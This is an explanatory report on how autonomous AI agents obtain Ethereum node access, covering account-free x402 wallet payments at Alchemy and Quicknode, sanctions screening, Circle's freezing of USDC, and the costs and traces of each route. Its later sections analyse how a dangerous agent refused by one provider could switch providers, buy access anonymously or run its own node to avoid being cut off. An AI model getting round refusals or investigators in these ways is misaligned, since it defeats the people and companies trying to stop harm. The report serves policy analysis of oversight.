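
A user could avoid revealing which balance they want by downloading the whole database and looking it up in their own copy. CryptoSlate cites an Ethereum research team's estimate that a tree with 33 million entries takes up about 1 gigabyte, which is too much to download for every balance check. Private information retrieval is a family of cryptographic methods that aim to reduce the download to kilobytes. The user sends an encrypted query, and the server computes a reply without learning which entry it concerns. Each query takes a lot of computation because the server generally has to process every entry, since skipping one would reveal that the user did not want it. The work was still at the research and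 prototype stage when CryptoSlate described it.

RPCh, a service that Wang and Van Cutsem compare with their own, hides who is making a request but not what the request says. It sends requests through a mixnet, a network of computers that relay messages so that those going in are hard to match with those coming out, and the node provider never receives the user's IP address. But RPCh lets only approved operators run the entry and exit points, so users still depend on those operators to let their requests through.

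## Whether an autonomous agent could do without the large providers

An autonomous agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools and sometimes money, without a person approving each step. If it trades tokens or pays for services on Ethereum, it needs a node just as a wallet user does. Until 2026, an agent that needed more than a free public endpoint usually relied on a person to open an account with a provider. Cloudflare reports that agents often give up on registering, arranging payment and creating API keys, and hand these tasks back to people. It attributes this to agents having no stable identity to register with and no built-in way to pay. That explanation is believable, though Cloudflare had a reason to stress the difficulty because it was announcing a product meant to solve it.

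### Buying access with a wallet

Quicknode (2026) announced on 17 February that any person or program with a wallet could buy access to more than 130 blockchain networks without an account. Alchemy launched a similar service later that month and advertised that it needed "no human in the loop". In both services, the wallet replaces the API key. The agent signs a message with its private key, and the provider uses the signature to check that the agent controls the wallet's address. According to Alchemy's documentation, the agent can then use the same services as a customer with an API key, including standard RPC requests.

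Both companies use x402, a payment standard that Coinbase developed. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that has been in the web's rules since the 1990s but that websites hardly ever used. The standard sets out how a server states its price and how a customer proves payment, but Circle's *What is x402?* stresses that it is not itself a payment system. It leaves the transfer of money to others, and sellers often hire a company called a facilitator to check and carry out the transfers.

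Suppose an agent has 5 USDC on Base and has to look up how much ether an address holds. It sends Alchemy an `eth_getBalance` request with a signed message. The agent has no credit yet, so Alchemy returns the code 402 with payment instructions and an amount, which is at least $1.

The agent then signs an authorization to move 1 USDC from its address to Alchemy's, and resends the original request with the signature attached. The signature covers a single transfer of a fixed amount, as Fireblocks' *x402 facilitator overview* explains, so Alchemy cannot use it to take more later. Alchemy passes the authorization to Coinbase's facilitator, which checks it and submits the transfer on Base. Alchemy credits the agent with $1, returns the ether balance and deducts the price of the request. The agent pays nothing more until the dollar runs out, when Alchemy sends another 402. Base says such a purchase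 takes seconds.

The agent does not need a node to pay. It signs the payment on its own computer, and the facilitator submits the transfer and covers the network fee. An agent that had lost every endpoint could therefore still buy access to a new one if it already held some USDC and the new provider was willing to sell.

### What it costs

Quicknode charges $0.001 for a request if the agent pays for each one separately. It also sells credits at $10 a million, and an ordinary RPC request uses one credit, so buying in advance is a hundred times cheaper. The Quicknode documentation lists a third method, which batches payments at $0.0001 a request, but so far it works only with test tokens.

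At launch, an agent could make up to 10,000 free requests with test tokens, which have no value. In June Quicknode raised the allowance to a million a month, according to its *1,000,000 Free x402 Requests. Every Month. No API Key* (2026). The free requests can read from and write to both main and test networks. An agent can therefore reach Ethereum without paying for access, although it still needs ether for transaction fees.

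An agent that sends one request a second makes about 2.6 million a month. After the free million, the rest would cost about $1,600 if paid for individually, or $20 with two bundles of credits. The credits would cost less than a home node, estimated at $27 to $48 a month. At 100 requests a second, they would cost about $2,580 a month, roughly twice what Dwellir charges an ordinary customer for the same volume.

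Quicknode also lets agents open ordinary accounts. Quicknode's *Agentic Infrastructure* (6 May 2026) explains that an agent can pay from its wallet and receive an API key without human involvement. *Agent Subscriptions* describes a single web request that both creates the account and starts a paid plan. The company's walkthrough for agents adds that there is no email link to confirm.

These offers changed less than announced, because free endpoints that required neither an account nor payment already existed, and malware had been using them for years. The new services give an agent larger allowances, access to more networks and a supplier with a reputation to protect. They also remove the sign-up step, where Cloudflare says many agents stop.

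### What the providers check

Coinbase's facilitator handles Alchemy's x402 payments, and Coinbase says it declines those that involve sanctioned or "high-risk" addresses. Its overview gives no criteria for calling an address high-risk, so a lawful customer whose payment fails may not learn why.

The facilitator runs this check when the agent tops up its balance, so if the US Treasury sanctions the agent's address the next day, the agent can keep spending its credit until the credit runs out or Alchemy intervenes. The facilitator checks the wallets in the payment, which may have nothing to do with the contract the agent is asking about. It normally receives the payment from Alchemy's server, so it cannot use the agent's IP address to work out the agent's country.

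Wallet screening is a feature of Coinbase's service, not of x402. A seller can settle payments itself or use another facilitator, such as the one from Fireblocks. Quicknode's launch post mentions an unnamed facilitator, and the company's x402 documentation does not mention wallet screening. That is weak evidence that no screening takes place, since a company may screen wallets without advertising it.

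Sanctions screening would do little to help a provider identify a dangerous agent. It checks for addresses that somebody has already investigated and linked to a sanctioned person or to crime, so an agent that nobody has investigated looks like any other new customer.

Quicknode's country restrictions predate its x402 service. Its December 2025 terms bar customers with IP addresses in Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Syria or Crimea from creating accounts or starting endpoints. An agent that buys single requests through x402 does neither, so it is unclear whether Quicknode applies the IP block to it. But the terms apply to all use, "through a registered account or otherwise", and also forbid use by or for the benefit of anyone under sanctions. Quicknode seems not to have revised the terms for agents, since they still require every customer to register and the x402 service does not.

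Alchemy's *Terms of Service* (2025) barred sanctioned people, customers in sanctioned countries, and payment with money in which a sanctioned person had an interest. These terms covered the agent service when it opened, since Alchemy (2026) told users of its agent software that they were accepting them. Alchemy's *Contracts* shows that a new version took effect on 12 November 2026, so the details may have changed, but US sanctions law still binds the company.

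Infura's owner, Consensys, takes a similar approach. Its *Terms of Use* require customers to declare that they are not under sanctions. A customer who lies can still connect, but the company has a clear reason to end the service once it finds out.

### What they can still cut off

A provider can recognise an agent's wallet every time it connects. Each request to Alchemy carries a signed message that identifies the wallet. Quicknode's prepaid customers exchange their signature for a pass that expires after an hour, and Quicknode can refuse to issue the next one. Its customers who pay per request reveal their wallet in each payment.

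Alchemy's 2025 terms let the company suspend access immediately if a customer's use might create a security risk or break the law. For smaller problems, it would first email the customer a warning and ask them to fix the problem. An agent that signed up with only a wallet may have no email address on file, so it may lose access without receiving a warning.

Quicknode can suspend anyone it believes is breaking its terms, and can close an account for any reason. It can also withdraw the free allowance from wallets that abuse it. Its x402 service is still an early release and lacks the reliability guarantees of its normal plans.

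The companies have given up the information they collected at registration. Anyone can create an address for free, so blocking one is a weaker measure than closing the account of a business with a name and a bank card. But a replacement wallet still needs money, and the blockchain publicly records where that money came from. Payments on Base are also public, so investigators can see, without asking the provider, that a wallet bought access. Alchemy's privacy notice lists IP addresses and approximate locations among the data the company may collect, which could link two wallets used by the same server.

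### Circle's power over the money

Circle, which issues USDC, can stop an address from moving its USDC. It did this on 8 August 2022, the day the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. ForkLog's *Circle freezes USDC on Tornado Cash addresses amid U.S. sanctions* (2022) reports that Circle froze at least 75,000 USDC. A Twitter user called banteg wrote that this money belonged to "unsuspecting Tornado users" and that Circle had also frozen 149 USDC in donations to the project. Circle responded that it was a regulated company and had blocked the addresses the Treasury designated.

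A freeze is harder to get around than a refusal by a node provider. If Infura rejects a transaction, another node can pass it on. When Circle blocks an address, the USDC smart contract itself rejects the transfer on every node, so an agent would not get around the freeze by running its own.

A freeze does not affect ether at the same address, so the agent could still pay network fees and use other contracts. But it might lose its account-free access even if no node provider refused it. Alchemy takes x402 payments only in USDC, while Quicknode also accepts USDG, another dollar stablecoin, on one network. Alchemy also supports MPP, a payment standard that allows credit cards, but the card's issuer could refuse the agent.

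In 2022 Circle worked from a government list of addresses. Nobody publishes such a list for AI agents, so an investigator would have to connect a wallet to an agent's conduct and then persuade Circle or a court to act. An agent that needs only a dollar for access may finish its task before that happens.

Whoever set up the agent may be able to stop its spending sooner. Alchemy describes an arrangement in which a custodian holds the private key and a person approves what the agent may do and for how long. The alternative is to keep the key on the agent's computer, as with the wallets that agents use to sign in to Alchemy and pay for its services. With a local key, the owner's main protection is to put only a small amount of money in the wallet.

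### Four routes after a refusal

The table compares the options an agent on Ethereum would have if one provider refused to serve it. The prices for accounts, operator markets and nodes come from the earlier comparisons, and the times for the first three routes are estimates.

| Route | Money | Time | Skill | Traces left | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with another provider | Free plan, or about $49 a month | Minutes, if sign-up succeeds | Registering, usually with an email address | Registration details, IP address, request logs | Provider, email service, card issuer |
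| Account-free access | From $1 at Alchemy; first million requests a month free at Quicknode | Seconds to minutes | Using a wallet and ready-made software | Wallet and IP addresses, request logs, public payments | Provider, facilitator, Circle |
| Market of many operators | A token deposit; $0.16 to $18.89 a channel in the PARP prototype | Minutes to hours | Obtaining the right token and connecting special software | Public deposits; IP address and requests visible to several operators | Gateway, individual operators |
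| Its own node | About $1,000 for a computer, or $27–48 a month over its life; probably more for a rented server | 12–24 hours with the faster clients | Administering and updating a server | Host's or internet company's records; IP address visible to peers | Host or internet company; block builders |

An account with a rival provider is a good remedy when one company has refused service by its own decision. It helps much less against a sanctions listing, which binds every US provider. Account-free access has the same weakness, because Alchemy, Quicknode, Coinbase and Circle are all American companies.

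A market of many operators helps only if the agent can reach them without going through a single gateway. Today, an agent would probably find the account-free offers simpler and cheaper.

Running its own node gives an agent the most independence from node providers. The agent would need a person's help to buy and set up a computer, so it would normally rent a server. Hosting companies usually want an account and a means of payment, both of which Cloudflare says agents lack. Alchemy's launch post promotes AgentCard, which gives agents their own credit cards to pay for things such as computing. The card has spending controls, so the agent would depend on the card's issuer as well as the host.

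### What agents have done so far

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has reported that agents in simplified test environments can complete a growing share of the steps needed to obtain and administer servers. It cautions that this does not mean they would succeed under real conditions.

There is no known case of an AI agent running its own node because a provider refused it, but this is only weak evidence that agents can't. Like the malware groups that Google studied, an agent has little reason to maintain a server with terabytes of fast storage while companies sell access for a dollar.

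An agent that can administer a server could probably install a node, since installation consists mostly of typing published commands and waiting. Keeping the node running for months would be harder, because the agent would have to pay the host on time and handle all maintenance and upgrades without help.

The evidence that software can pay for access is better. Coinbase says its facilitator has processed more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million on Base and Solana, an average of about 28 cents each. These figures show that the payment system works at scale, but they do not measure how many AI agents use it on their own initiative, because they do not separate agents from ordinary programs that follow a fixed script.

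### The case for refusing

Refusing to serve a dangerous agent can be useful even if the agent eventually finds another provider. The search takes time and money, and each new company may record the agent's wallet, IP address and time of visit. Investigators can compare those records, and any of the companies may notice something wrong.

An agent that has $5 and will run for a day faces almost no extra cost. If Alchemy refuses it, it can try Quicknode within minutes. At one request a second, Quicknode's million free requests would last more than 11 days. One provider's refusal would therefore stop this agent only if it had a single endpoint built in and was not capable enough to look for another.

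If all the providers refused the agent, it would have to run its own node, but it could not afford a suitable server, and synchronising the node might take most of its day. However, dozens of companies would have to recognise the same agent within hours, and several of the services that Google contacted about North Korean malware never replied. The records would be more useful afterwards, for tracing whoever started the agent.

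An agent that has a steady income and a server with enough disk space, and that runs for months, could synchronise its own node while still using a provider. A later refusal would then not delay it. If the refusal came first, the agent would need another endpoint for about a day, and a dollar's worth of access might cover that. Once the node was synchronised, no node provider could stop the agent from reading Ethereum or sending transactions to the network, although block builders could still leave those transactions out.

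Refusing to serve this agent could reduce the evidence against it. While it uses Alchemy, the company can see which addresses it looks up and when, but once it runs its own node, those lookups stay on its own server. Investigators might therefore prefer the provider to keep serving the agent for a while, if the law allows that and the agent is not doing serious harm.

This agent was already renting its server, so it depended on a hosting company before any provider refused it. A supporter of refusal could reply that the node ties the agent to the host, which has more power over it than Alchemy does. The host knows who pays, and it can switch off both the agent and the node if they run on the same server. But refusal increases the host's power only over an agent that previously ran somewhere else.

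The persistent agent would depend more on providers on Solana or Base than on Ethereum, because nodes on those chains need much larger machines. It would therefore be much worse off if providers there refused to serve it.

### The cost to everyone else

The opposing argument is that refusals mostly hurt ordinary users, while a capable agent finds access elsewhere. How true this is depends on what the provider refuses. If Quicknode blocks one wallet because its owner has been attacking other people's contracts, other customers lose nothing. But if Quicknode blocks a wallet by mistake, its owner may have trouble getting it unblocked, especially without an account or a name on file.

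The burden becomes much heavier if providers try to keep the agent from coming back. They would have to know who each customer was, which would mean closing the free endpoints, no longer selling access without an account, and checking everyone's identity at registration. A student testing an idea would then have to show documents to read public data. Some people would refuse for privacy reasons, and others would have no documents that a US company accepts.

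Such a rule would do little against a persistent agent that runs its own node, but it might well stop a short-lived agent, because Cloudflare says agents give up at registration. The agents it stopped would therefore tend to be poorer and less capable, and a person could still register on an agent's behalf. Whether this justifies checking the identity of every wallet user and developer depends on how much damage a weak agent could do in a day, which nobody has measured.

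A freeze can miss its target in the same way. According to banteg, the 75,000 USDC that Circle froze in 2022 belonged to people who had deposited it in a service that criminals also used. If an agent kept its money in a shared pool, freezing the pool's address would also freeze everyone else's deposits, whereas Circle could freeze the agent's own wallet without affecting anyone else, provided that someone had identified it in time.
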